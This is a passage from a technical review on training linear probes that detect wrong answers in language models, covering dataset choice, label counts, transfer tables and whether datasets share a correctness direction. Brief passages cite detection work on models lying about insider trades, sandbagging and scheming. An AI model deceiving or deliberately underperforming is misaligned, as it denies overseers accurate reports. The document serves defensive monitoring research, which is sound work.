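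The contrast with written answers is also not clear-cut. In Cho and colleagues' tests, three sources closed 43–89% of the gap for instruction-tuned models, while six sources left a substantial gap when models answered for themselves. But Cho and colleagues' targets were short factual questions and claims, whereas Azizian and colleagues' included mathematics and biology. Written answers are also split equally between right and wrong, which removes the problem of differing success rates. Cho and colleagues leave open whether their results extend to answers that a model generates freely.

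To separate these explanations, an experimenter could use the same questions and pool sizes for both kinds of answer. The half that uses the model's own answers would take little compute on Azizian and colleagues' seven datasets. The experimenter would fit one probe to each single dataset (7), pair (21), set of four (35) and set of six (7), and test each of these 70 probes on every dataset outside its pool. At under three minutes per probe, the fitting would take less than 3.5 hours for each model.

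## Choosing the kinds of dataset and the examples from each

A builder with a fixed number of graded answers can draw them from more datasets or take more from each. The evidence favours more datasets, provided each new one adds a kind of question the others don't cover. One or two hundred answers are often enough to find a usable direction for one kind of question, and thousands more of that kind do little to help the probe on a different kind. It is harder to tell which datasets already cover others, but a small transfer test can show this.

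### How many examples from each dataset

Liu and colleagues' pooled probe did about as well with 10 training examples per dataset (410 in total) as with 800 per dataset. Their method also uses 100 validation examples from each dataset to choose attention heads, so anyone copying it would need about 4,500 labeled examples.

When training probes on a model's own answers, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues got a fairly good probe from 160 TriviaQA questions and saw no further gain beyond 2,560. Larger models needed fewer questions. But TriviaQA covers many topics, so even 160 of its questions are quite varied. The same number of questions about cities might not work as well.

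The probe needed more TriviaQA questions to transfer to simple sums than to any other test dataset. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that arithmetic errors vary so much that it takes many of them to average out the differences. This explanation doesn't fit their experiment well, because the probe was trained on trivia questions, which included no arithmetic errors.

A simple model shows why extra labels stop helping. Suppose the hidden states vary equally in $d$ independent directions, and the average correct and incorrect answers are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart in both the source and the target. A difference-of-means probe trained on $n$ answers of each class then has an AUROC of about

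$$\Phi\left(\frac{\Delta^2\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta^2 + 2d/n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\theta$ is the angle between the source's true direction and the target's. The term $2d/n$ comes from noise in the two averages.

When $\Delta$ = 1.2 and $d$ = 50, the AUROC on new questions from the source, where $\theta$ is zero, is 0.73 with 160 labels, 0.80 with 2,560 and still 0.80 with 48,540. On a target with $\cos\theta$ = 0.3, the same three probes score 0.57, 0.60 and 0.60. More labels reduce the noise but don't change the angle, so the target score levels off far below the 0.80 reached on the source. This would explain why training on more trivia questions didn't improve transfer to GSM8K.

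A few examples can also be enough because the labels are too easy to predict. According to *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026), the label can be predicted from the words alone in many public safety datasets, so probes reach their best performance with few labels. The paper's own six datasets, with up to a million labels each, consist of minimal pairs, which are two texts that differ only in the words that decide the label. Answers written for a dataset can also be too easy to classify. If the wrong answers in some of Liu and colleagues' datasets were recognizable by GPT-4's style, ten examples may have been enough for a probe to learn that style, and it would need more for a model's own answers.

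Datasets on which the model does well contain few wrong answers, but they may still be usable as sources. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) bases the claim in its title on tests with spam and dishonest statements, including one with 1,750 negative examples and only a few positive ones. However, spam is probably easier to recognise than a wrong answer.

Which answers a builder grades also matters. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained linear after-answer probes on about 2,000 questions, each asking for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. They mostly used questions that the model answered correctly by default, and paired each correct answer with a wrong one that the model gave when sampled at random. Both answers belong to the same question, so the probe can't tell them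 apart by recognising hard questions.

On new questions, these probes ranked right answers above wrong ones more often than any score based on the model's output probabilities, with an average relative advantage of 40%. This shows that about 500 questions for each kind of fact can train a useful probe, but it isn't evidence of transfer, because the test questions asked for the same four kinds of fact as the training questions.

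### Why some concepts need more examples

The most detailed learning curves come from Checkervarty, who in October 2026 published results for probes trained on 10 to 590 examples and tested on 14 sets of conversations. The probes detect three concepts, and correctness is not one of them:

- **High-stakes situations** (four test sets): chatbot conversations, medical records, doctor–patient dialogues and tool-calling agents.
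- **Harmful replies** (four test sets): decisions by AI systems, advice on everyday dilemmas, answers to dangerous requests, and ordinary chats.
- **Following instructions** (six test sets): each has its own way of failing, such as refusing a harmless request, contradicting a supplied source or repeating the answer to an earlier question.

Language models wrote the training conversations. Some prompts described only the concept, while more detailed ones also described each kind of test conversation. With the detailed prompts, probes on Gemma 3 27B gave these results across the four models that wrote the data:

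| Concept | Examples needed to reach the plateau | AUROC lost by using 80 examples instead of 590 |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 110–170 | 0.007–0.024 |
| Harmful replies | 110–350 | 0.013–0.055 |
| Following instructions | 350 to more than 590 | 0.076–0.208 |

The ceilings for all three concepts are about 0.98, so a probe with enough of the right data can detect instruction-following as well as it detects the other two.

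To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted each one with

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}$$

where $A(n)$ is the AUROC with $n$ examples, $L$ is the starting level, $U$ is the level the curve approaches and $k$ is its steepness. The half-gain size $m$ is the number of examples that gives half of the gain from $L$ to $U$. If $L$ = 0.5, $U$ = 0.9, $m$ = 20 and $k$ = 1, the AUROC is 0.70 with 20 examples, 0.82 with 80 and 0.86 with 180.

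The median half-gain size was 22 examples for high-stakes situations, 22 for harmful replies and 164 for following instructions. The test set explained 42–45% of the variation in half-gain size (on a log scale), mostly because of the concept the test set belonged to. The model that wrote the data, the model being probed and the level of detail in the prompt together explained less than 10%. The medians are a better guide than single estimates, because the 95% interval spans more than a factor of ten for a third of the curves.

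### How well one kind covers the others

Instruction-following had six kinds of test conversation and the other concepts had four, so it might have needed more examples just because it had more kinds. Checkervarty tested this with three coverage statistics:

- **R** is the half-gain size with a mixture of all kinds, divided by the half-gain size with only the kind being tested. If any kind of example is as useful as any other, R is 1. If $K$ kinds don't help each other at all, only one example in $K$ is useful and R is about $K$.
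- **G** is the share of the mixture's gain that remains after removing all examples of the kind being tested.
- **T** is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others.

The table gives medians for real conversations, with those for generated conversations in brackets:

| Concept | Kinds | Half-gain size with one kind | R | G | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 4 | 12 (7) | 1.5 (1.2) | 0.95 (0.95) | 0.87 (0.98) |
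| Harmful replies | 4 | 9 (7) | 2.5 (2.1) | 0.76 (0.90) | 0.75 (0.86) |
| Following instructions | 6 | 17 (11) | 4.7 (5.3) | 0.51 (0.67) | 0.59 (0.80) |

When the training and test examples are of the same kind, the half-gain size is only 7–17 examples for every concept. For high-stakes situations, training on one kind is nearly enough for the others, and a probe trained without examples of the test kind still gets 95% of the gain. For following instructions, the probe needs examples of each kind, and leaving one out removes a third to a half of the gain on that kind. On real conversations, Checkervarty attributes 66% of the gap in half-gain size between instruction-following and the other two concepts to coverage. On generated conversations, it attributes 79% of the gap to coverage.

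With the total held at 590 examples, describing the kinds in the prompt raised the AUROC for following instructions from 0.71 to 0.84 and for high-stakes situations from 0.88 to 0.93, averaged over the four models that wrote the data. The AUROC for harmful replies stayed at 0.89. The detailed prompts also made the training data more like the test data, so greater variety may not explain all of the improvement.

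Since a full set of learning curves is expensive, Checkervarty estimates R from T:

$$\hat R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

This is a straight line from R = 1 at perfect transfer (T = 1) to R = $K$ at chance (T = 0.5). For following instructions on real conversations, it gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, and the measured value was 4.7. The estimate was within a factor of two of the measured R for 12 of the 14 test sets on real conversations and 8 of the 13 on generated ones.

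T works for comparing concepts but not kinds within a concept. Among the six kinds of instruction-following, T was almost uncorrelated with the half-gain size. A builder can use T to estimate the total number of labels, but not to decide that biology needs twice as many as history.

Transfer between kinds of dataset can also work in only one direction. A probe trained on real examples of needless refusals scored near chance on every other kind of instruction-following, but probes trained on the other kinds got 85% of the usual gain on refusals. A refusal dataset would therefore be a poor choice as the only source, and it adds fairly little to a pool that already has the other kinds.

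Correctness probes may transfer well among factual datasets, as probes for high-stakes situations do, but poorly to more distant tasks, as probes for instruction-following do. In *DRIFT* (2026), a detector of factual errors trained on one of four datasets mostly scored an AUROC of 0.72–0.88 on the others when it used only the question, and 0.75–0.93 when it also used the answer. All these scores come from one fixed layer of Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, so the layer was not chosen using the target dataset's labels. By contrast, probes trained on TriviaQA did little better than chance on GSM8K.

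### Which differences make a new kind

Datasets can differ in subject, number of reasoning steps, answer format, supplied context and prompt wording. Any of these differences might make a dataset count as a new kind, but some matter more than others.

The best evidence on reasoning steps comes from *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, April 2026), in which probes were trained on true and false statements that take different numbers of steps to check. The simplest statements are about which country a city is in. Harder ones are about how many cities in a list are in a given country, so the model has to recall where each city is and keep count. A third group consists of sums with one, two or three operations. The city statements all draw on the same knowledge, so the subject stays fixed while the number of steps changes.

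For Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on the simplest city statements transferred well to negated statements and to pairs of facts, but poorly to counts over five or six cities. Training on counts over two cities didn't help much. That probe scored 0.57 on counts over five cities, where the ceiling was 0.82. The ceiling fell from about 1.0 to 0.8 when the list grew from two cities to three, then hardly changed up to five. With two cities, the model can check each one separately, so the drop seems to come when it has to count, not with each added city.

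In some of these tests, transfer depended more on the number of steps a problem required than on its subject. A probe trained on sums with one operation scored 0.96 on the simple city statements but did much worse on sums with two operations. On the models' own answers, the TriviaQA probes similarly transferred well to simple sums but not to GSM8K's word problems. Sorting datasets only into "facts" and "mathematics" could therefore put an easy arithmetic set in the wrong group.

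The evidence from Poulis and colleagues is limited to written statements and models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The harder statements are also longer, so length may explain some of the failures. For sums with three operations, the ceiling was as low as 0.59 with one prompt, which leaves little for any probe to transfer.

Changing the prompt wording can also create a new kind of dataset. Poulis and colleagues gave the model each statement either alone or after the question "Is the following correct?", with "Answer:" at the end. Probes trained without the question often did worse when it was present. For simple facts, the drop was sharp at some layers and small at others, while for counting it was consistently large. Different wordings of the question gave similar directions, so whether the prompt asked for a judgment mattered more than how it asked.

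Asking the model for a judgment in the prompt can also improve transfer. A probe trained on two-operation sums transferred weakly to simple facts without the question, but scored 0.96 with it. Adding random words of the same total length did not have this effect. In the Gemma models, the question mainly helped probes trained on counting rather than arithmetic, so the benefit may not carry over to another model. The safest approach is to use the deployed system's prompt for every source dataset.

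In the transfer tests described earlier, Azizian and colleagues found that biology questions separated from general factual questions, which suggests that subject can matter even when all the questions ask for facts. Cho and colleagues' TruthfulQA probes may have failed on HaluEval because of its answer format, but HaluEval's passages may also explain the failure. Supplied context seems to matter less by itself, since Azizian and colleagues' TriviaQA questions came with a passage and still grouped with plain factual questions.

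### Choosing datasets with a transfer table

These differences are useful for listing candidates, but only a test shows which candidates cover each other in a particular model. Checkervarty's T suggests a procedure:

1. List candidate source datasets that differ in subject, steps, format and context. Leave out the datasets reserved for the final test.
2. Grade a small number of answers from each, half of them right and half wrong, using the deployed system's prompt.
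3. Train a probe on each dataset at one fixed layer and test it on all the others. Estimate each dataset's ceiling by cross-validation.
4. Put datasets that transfer well to each other in one group, and keep the dataset that covers the rest of its group best.
5. Spend the remaining labels on the kept datasets, with the most going to groups that have the fewest labels.
6. Train on the kept datasets and test on the dropped ones, to check that they really are covered.

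The third step needs a layer that suits all the candidates. In Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues' probes for simple city statements were nearly perfect on their own data from layer 4 onward. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 ranked almost every false statement above the true ones, but this problem disappeared in the middle layers. A table built at layer 8 would have put the two datasets in separate groups, and a builder would have collected labels that weren't needed at a better layer.

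Checkervarty's ceilings were close to 1.0, so a low T meant poor coverage. Ceilings for correctness are often much lower, so each transfer score has to be scaled by the target's ceiling:

$$\text{coverage of } j \text{ by } i = \frac{A_{ij} - 0.5}{A_{jj} - 0.5}$$

Here $A_{ij}$ is the AUROC of a probe trained on dataset $i$ and tested on dataset $j$, and $A_{jj}$ is the ceiling for $j$. Coverage is 0% at chance and 100% at the ceiling. If the ceiling is 1.0, coverage equals $2T - 1$, so Checkervarty's estimate becomes $\hat R = 1 + (K-1)(1 - \text{mean coverage})$. No one seems to have tested this version on correctness probes.

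### An example with 1,000 labels

Suppose a builder has five candidate datasets and can afford 1,000 labels. Grading 100 answers from each dataset uses 500 and gives this invented table of AUROCs, with the ceilings in bold:

| Trained on | Trivia | Geography | Word problems | Algebra | Passage questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | **0.80** | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Geography | 0.66 | **0.85** | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
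| Word problems | 0.56 | 0.55 | **0.75** | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| Algebra | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.71 | **0.80** | 0.55 |
| Passage questions | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.52 | **0.78** |

Trivia covers (0.82 − 0.5) / (0.85 − 0.5) = 91% of geography, but geography covers only 53% of trivia, so the builder keeps trivia. Word problems cover 87% of algebra and algebra covers 84% of word problems, so either would do, and the builder keeps word problems. No other dataset covers more than 43% of the passage questions, so they form their own group.

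With only 100 labels per dataset, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.05, and a coverage figure can easily be wrong by 15 points. The difference between 91% and 53% is probably real, but the difference between 87% and 84% is well within that error. When two datasets differ by so little, the builder could choose the one that is easier to grade.

The factual group and the mathematics group already have 200 labels each, and the passage questions have 100. The other 500 labels bring the three groups to about the same size:

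| Dataset | Labels used for the table | New labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 100 | 130 | 230 |
| Geography | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Word problems | 100 | 130 | 230 |
| Algebra | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Passage questions | 100 | 240 | 340 |

An even split over the five datasets would have given the passage questions only 200 labels and the other two groups 400 each. If most of the deployed system's questions came with a passage, moving still more labels to the passage questions would make sense.

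Geography and algebra get no new labels, but the builder can use their 200 existing ones twice. The first use is to test a probe trained only on trivia, word problems and passage questions, which should score close to the ceiling on both geography and algebra. If it does, the builder can then add the 200 labels to the final probe's training data.

The table also gives a rough idea of whether 1,000 labels are enough. The mean coverage over the 20 pairs of different datasets is 31%, so an even mixture of the five needs about 1 + 4 × 0.69 = 3.8 times as many labels as a single kind. If the learning curve on trivia alone has a half-gain size of 60, the mixture's would be about 230, and 1,000 labels would give 81% of the possible gain if $k$ = 1. Checkervarty's estimate of R can be wrong by a factor of two or three, so this calculation can show that 100 labels are too few, but not whether 1,000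 are better than 800.

### What pairwise transfer can miss

Pooling two groups of datasets may work better than the scores of single-source probes suggest. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on examples of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) failed on the five types of true and false statement, but the probe trained on all the data did well on both.

A more varied pool doesn't always produce this benefit. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues trained guard models (language models fine-tuned to flag unsafe conversations) on six kinds of failure together and tested them on a seventh. They compared the results with the combined detections of models that had each added only one of the six to their training. Training on all six together clearly helped when the seventh kind was hidden tool use or scheming, but made little difference for most other kinds.

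The groups can also change when the model does. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports much better transfer between sycophancy and the other types of truth in base models than in the chat models made from them. A builder who moves from a base model to its chat version, or to a new release, should therefore repeat the transfer test before reusing the same datasets. This mostly takes computing time if the builder has kept the questions and the new model's answers are easy to grade automatically.

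## Testing whether datasets share one correctness direction

How much pooling datasets can help depends on how similar their correctness directions are. If they all shared one direction, a probe trained on one source with enough labels would work on all the others, and more datasets would add nothing. If the directions were completely separate, no number of unrelated datasets would help with a new one. Most published transfer scores fall between these extremes, and researchers disagree about why. Azizian and colleagues conclude that each task has its own direction, while *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that general and specific directions coexist.

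### A model with shared and specific parts

The following model is an illustration and isn't fitted to any data. It assumes whitened hidden states, which are rescaled so that they vary equally in every direction within each class. The correctness direction of dataset $i$ is

$$d_i = g + s_i$$

where $g$ is common to all datasets and $s_i$ belongs to dataset $i$ alone. The specific parts are perpendicular to $g$ and to each other. The shared part has squared length 1, and each specific part has squared length $v$.

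The cosine of two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. A pooled probe that averages $K$ source directions keeps all of $g$, but the specific parts average out, so its squared length is $1 + v/K$. An unseen target's direction has squared length $1 + v$. The two directions have only $g$ in common, so their dot product is 1 and

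$$\cos\theta = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+v/K}\,\sqrt{1+v}}$$

Adding sources brings the first square root closer to 1. The second comes from the target's specific part and doesn't depend on $K$.

With plenty of labels, the formula for AUROC in the previous section becomes $\Phi(\Delta\cos\theta/\sqrt{2})$, where $\Delta$ is the distance between the average right and wrong answers in standard deviations. If the ceiling is 0.85, the model gives:

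| Source datasets | Cosine, $v=1$ | AUROC, $v=1$ | Cosine, $v=9$ | AUROC, $v=9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.698 | 0.10 | 0.541 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.725 | 0.13 | 0.556 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.744 | 0.18 | 0.572 |
| 8 | 0.67 | 0.755 | 0.22 | 0.589 |
| 16 | 0.69 | 0.761 | 0.25 | 0.603 |
| 40 | 0.70 | 0.765 | 0.29 | 0.616 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.768 | 0.32 | 0.628 |

When the shared and specific parts are equally large ($v=1$), the score plateaus at eight sources, since going to 16 adds only 0.006. That plateau is almost 0.10 below the ceiling, and unlimited sources would close little of the gap. When the specific part dominates ($v=9$), the score rises slowly until about 32 sources and levels off far below the ceiling. When the shared part dominates ($v=0.25$), a single source scores 0.80 and the score plateaus at two. An early plateau can therefore mean that the datasets share a lot, but we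 have to compare the score with the ceiling to tell whether they share enough.

Real datasets also come in groups, which the model leaves out. Suppose each direction has a shared part with squared length 1, a group part with squared length 2 and a specific part with squared length 1. One source from the target's group has a cosine of 0.75 with the target. The average of eight sources from eight other groups has a cosine of 0.43, and replacing one of them with the related source raises it only to 0.53. The related source does better alone because the average gives it a weight of only one eighth. This could explain the surprising drop on TriviaQA in Azizian and colleagues' pooled test.

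### The case for separate directions

Azizian and colleagues compared the directions of probes trained on their seven datasets of graded answers. Most pairs had a cosine below 0.5, and only the most similar ones, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, were above 0.7. Probes tended to transfer better between pairs with a higher cosine (correlation 0.59). The cosine therefore accounts for about a third of the variation in transfer.

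They describe cosines below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, but a cosine of 0.4 is far from orthogonal in 3,584 dimensions, where two random directions would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. Even if the probes effectively used only 100 dimensions, random directions would usually have a cosine within 0.2 of zero. In the model above, a cosine of 0.5 between two datasets' directions means that the shared part makes up half of each direction's squared length.

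Azizian and colleagues also trained sparse probes, in which most of the weights are zero. These probes did about as well as ordinary ones, and their nonzero weights show which of the 3,584 numbers they use. For most pairs of datasets, the overlap between the numbers their probes use was under 15%. It was over 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and probes also transfer well between those two datasets.

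A small overlap between sparse probes is only weak evidence that datasets have different correctness directions, because hidden states are redundant. If two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, one probe might use the first and another the second. The probes would then have no overlap and a cosine of zero, even though they agreed on the score of every answer. The overlap between datasets should therefore be compared with the overlap between two runs on the same data, which was only 47% for Vaddi and Vaddi's sparse classifiers.

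The most direct test was whether the other six directions could be combined to make the target's direction. Azizian and colleagues restricted the probe to

$$\theta_\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{6}\alpha_i\theta_i$$

where $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_6$ are the directions from the other datasets, and used the target's labels to fit only the six weights $\alpha_i$ and an offset. The result was worse than a probe trained freely on the target. They conclude that the target's direction lies outside the space that the other six span.

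That conclusion is right, but it doesn't mean the datasets share nothing. In the illustrative model, the best weights are equal, so the best combination is the pooled average. With $v=1$ and six sources, it has a cosine of 0.65 with the target and an AUROC of 0.75, which would fall short of the 0.85 ceiling even though half of each direction is shared. Showing that the datasets share nothing would require the best combination to have an AUROC close to 0.5.

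Azizian and colleagues also added up all seven separately trained directions, including the target's. The sum did about as well as their seven-dataset probe, which came close to the ceiling. They take this as a sign that the directions are nearly orthogonal, since overlapping directions would interfere. But directions that overlap with the same sign reinforce each other. If seven equally long directions were orthogonal on whitened data, their sum would have a cosine of only 0.38 with each, and a ceiling of 0.85 would fall to 0.65. The sum's good performance suggests that either the directions share something or each one hardly affects the scores on other datasets.

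### Why a low cosine can be misleading

An ordinary cosine treats every dimension of the hidden state equally, but hidden states vary much more in some dimensions than in others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* estimates that its data effectively vary in fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. Two probes can have quite different weights in the other dimensions with little effect on their scores.

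The Mahalanobis cosine corrects for this by weighting the comparison by how the target's hidden states vary:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the target's hidden states. The result equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the target's answers.

Suppose two probes have weights (1, 3, 0) and (1, 0, 3). Their plain cosine is 1/10 = 0.10. If the first number in the hidden state has a variance of 1, the other two have a variance of 0.01, and all three are uncorrelated, the Mahalanobis cosine is 1/1.09 = 0.92. The two probes give almost the same ranking, but someone who put the plain cosine into the model above would get $v = 9$ and conclude that pooling is nearly hopeless.

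*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that, for Llama 3.3 70B, a linear fit on Mahalanobis cosines explains 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for plain cosines. Most plain cosines were near zero, both for dataset pairs that transferred almost perfectly, such as definitions to empirical facts (AUROC 0.99), and for pairs that transferred poorly, such as sycophancy to definitions (0.60).

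The relationship also holds in other models and for other kinds of label. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested it on 24 datasets and report these values of $R^2$:

| Model and labels | Mahalanobis cosine | Plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, truth and lies | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, truth and lies | 0.935 | 0.530 |
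| Qwen 2.5 7B, truth and lies | 0.994 | 0.656 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, gender of a person in the text | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, standard language tasks | 0.936 | 0.057 |

These results show that plain cosine is a poor measure, but they don't show that datasets share a direction. A probe whose scores correlate with those of a good probe for the target will naturally rank the target's answers well. The Mahalanobis cosine also needs labelled target data, and anyone who has that can measure the AUROC directly, so it is more useful for explaining a transfer result than for predicting one.

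Ying and colleagues prove why the relationship is nearly a straight line, and their proof shows when it breaks down. They assume equal numbers of each class and normally distributed scores. If $s$ is the distance between the classes along the transferred probe's direction, in standard deviations, and $z$ is the largest distance along any direction, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma = \frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1+z^2/4}{1+s^2/4}}$$

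Both rise with $s$ and flatten out in similar ways, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. The slope depends on $z$ unless $z$ is large. In their data, $z$ was above 20 for every dataset, so all the datasets followed nearly the same line.

Correctness probes often have much lower ceilings. At a ceiling of 0.85 ($z$ of about 1.5), a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.5 gives an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.79 when the ceiling is close to 1. In simulations with values of $z$ from 0.1 to 2, Ying and colleagues found that a single line for all datasets had an $R^2$ of only 0.67. The relationship was also weaker for difference-of-means probes ($R^2$ = 0.79). It is therefore safest to use logistic regression and compare cosines only among targets with similar ceilings.

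Too few labels can also make a cosine low. In the earlier example, where hidden states vary in 50 directions and class means are 1.2 standard deviations apart, two difference-of-means probes trained on separate samples of the *same* dataset would have a cosine of only 0.54 with 160 labels each, and 0.26 with 50 each. A cosine of 0.25 between probes from two datasets could therefore be due to sampling noise, even if the datasets share one correctness direction. For each dataset, the cosine between two probes trained on separate halves shows how much this noise lowers the cosine.

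Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, found good transfer between datasets whose correctness directions had low cosines. They computed each dataset's direction as the average difference between right and wrong multiple-choice answers on 50 questions. In five models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, the cosines between the directions for ARC, MMLU high-school biology and TruthfulQA were at most 0.31. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, all three cosines were under 0.16, yet the ARC direction picked the right biology answer 20 percentage points more often than choosing the answer to which the model gave the highest probability.

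The biology direction brought no improvement in that model, which Armstrong and colleagues attribute to MMLU's small validation sets (10–30 questions per subject). The low cosine may therefore partly reflect a poor estimate of the biology direction. On TruthfulQA, the ARC direction gained only 5–13 points in the three smallest models, compared with 38–45 for TruthfulQA's own direction. This difference is better evidence of a large dataset-specific part than the biology result is. The paper is now titled *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests a more cautious view of its comparison with the model's own probabilities.

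Even the same statements can give nearly perpendicular directions when the prompt changes. Poulis and colleagues compared two probes for simple facts, one with a question in the prompt and one without. The plain cosine between them was close to zero in the early and middle layers and stayed low in later ones. A low cosine between datasets with different prompts may therefore have little to do with their subject matter.

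### The case for general and specific directions together

The joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* shows that one direction can work for all the datasets. To find out whether they also have separate directions, Ying and colleagues used a procedure they call Stratified INLP. It is based on iterative nullspace projection, which trains a probe, removes its direction from every hidden state, and trains again on what remains. If $u$ is the probe's direction scaled to length 1, each removal replaces $h$ with

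$$h - (u^\top h)\,u$$

The next probe must use a perpendicular direction. Stratified INLP applies this in two stages:

1. Train on all datasets together and repeatedly remove the direction found. Then do the same for smaller groups of datasets, to remove directions that only some of them share.
2. Train on each dataset separately, using only what is left.

The first direction from the combined data was 85% accurate on logical statements, its lowest score, and about 100% accurate on insider trading, where a model lies about its reasons for a trade. The next four directions also did well on all the datasets. After the shared directions were removed, probes trained on one dataset still did well on that dataset but scored close to chance on most others. The paper gives inconsistent counts of how many shared directions were removed, from 14 to 22, so it is hard to say how much the datasets have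 in common. But the results after removal show that each dataset has information about truth that probes for the others don't use.

The other procedure, LEACE, removes everything a linear classifier could use to predict one label, while changing the hidden states as little as possible. Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth at a time and retrained all the probes. Scores on the erased type fell to chance. The other probes still did almost perfectly on their own data, but they now transferred to some datasets and failed on others. The datasets they failed on depended on both the erased type and the training data.

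This pattern suggests that many directions are common to some datasets but not all. Ying and colleagues fitted a model to the transfer scores before and after erasure, and the most important directions in it were those shared by three to six datasets. The exact numbers may depend on the fitting method, which favours explanations with few directions. Still, the erasure results fit the illustrative model better when it has groups than when it has a single shared part.

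The dataset-specific parts don't have to be perpendicular either. In Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues measured a general truth direction and one that reverses when a statement contains "not". At layer 7, the reversing direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth, compared with 10% for the general one. At layer 12 they explained about 33% each, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Pooling one dataset of plain statements with one of negated statements would cancel the reversing part, whereas perpendicular parts shrink only gradually as datasets are added, so one well-chosen dataset could help more here than many unrelated ones.

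A direction that works on all datasets may not correspond to anything the model uses. Ying and colleagues added directions to Llama 3.1 8B's internal activations while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured on a log scale how much more probable the right answer was than a wrong one. The specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction reduced it by 0.07. They suggest that the general direction may be a sum of specific ones. Both changes are small, and using only factual test questions favours directions trained on facts.

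### A shared direction can exist without a pool finding it

A direction can work on every dataset in a pool even if the datasets share no correctness direction. Suppose ten datasets have perpendicular directions, and right and wrong answers are six standard deviations apart in each. On whitened data, the sum of the ten directions would score an AUROC of about 0.91 on all ten datasets, but 0.5 on an eleventh whose direction is perpendicular to the others. A sum like this could explain the joint-training result in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. The general directions from Stratified INLP don't show whether the datasets share a direction, because that procedure also trained on every dataset it used for testing.

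Different training data answer different questions about a target:

| Training data | What a high score on the target shows |
|---|---|
| The target alone | The target has a correctness direction |
| The sources and the target | One direction works for all of them |
| The sources, with target labels used only to weight their directions | The source directions contain what the target needs |
| The sources alone | Training on the pool finds a direction that transfers |

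Only the last result is useful to someone who has no labels from the target. A wide gap between the second and last results can mean that a suitable direction exists but can't be identified from the sources. It can also mean that including the target in the pool added a part specific to that target.

*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) measures a similar gap for lies and sabotage. The source probe scored AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.706 on two versions of an insider-trading test and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. When the experimenters limited the data to 100 main directions of variation and trained on each target instead, the scores rose to 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. Those 100 directions therefore contained the information, but training on the source data picked the wrong direction for the targets. The target probes didn't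 have to work on the source as well, so the experiment doesn't show that source and target share a direction.

Cho and colleagues describe their transfer failures similarly, since each dataset has a correctness signal in a space of a few dimensions. They report an absolute cosine of only 0.08 between the TruthfulQA and HaluEval directions. But the TruthfulQA probes had AUROCs as low as 0.18 on HaluEval, and unrelated directions would give 0.5. By Ying and colleagues' formula, an AUROC of 0.18 implies a Mahalanobis cosine of about −0.5, so in the model with that score, the two directions were partly opposed on HaluEval's answers. The plain cosine doesn't show this.

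*The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) also finds that the average difference between right and wrong answers is orthogonal across datasets. It describes this as compatible with the successful transfer in *DRIFT*, because a classifier can reweight several directions even when the average differences aren't aligned.

The two sides of the dispute also used different kinds of data. Azizian and colleagues used models' own graded answers, while most of the datasets in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* consist of true and false statements, or lies that a model told under pressure or to please a user. A sycophantic answer, for example, counts as a lie because the model changed its answer to match the user's, whether or not its first answer was right. That paper's results are therefore little direct evidence on whether ordinary graded answers share a correctness direction.

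The ceilings also differ, which alone could produce much of the disagreement. Probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* scored above 0.95 on their own datasets. In the illustrative model, a large pool with $v=9$ has a cosine of about 0.32 with the target. That cosine gives an AUROC of 0.91 if right and wrong answers are six standard deviations apart, but only 0.63 if the ceiling is 0.85. One research group could therefore report excellent transfer and another near failure, even if the correctness directions in their datasets were equally weakly aligned.

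### Running the test on graded answers

A builder can test for a shared direction with the same graded answers used to draw the curve:

1. Use one prompt and one layer for every dataset, and balance the labels as before.
2. Train two probes on separate halves of each dataset, and measure how well their scores correlate on held-out answers. This shows how much noise there is.
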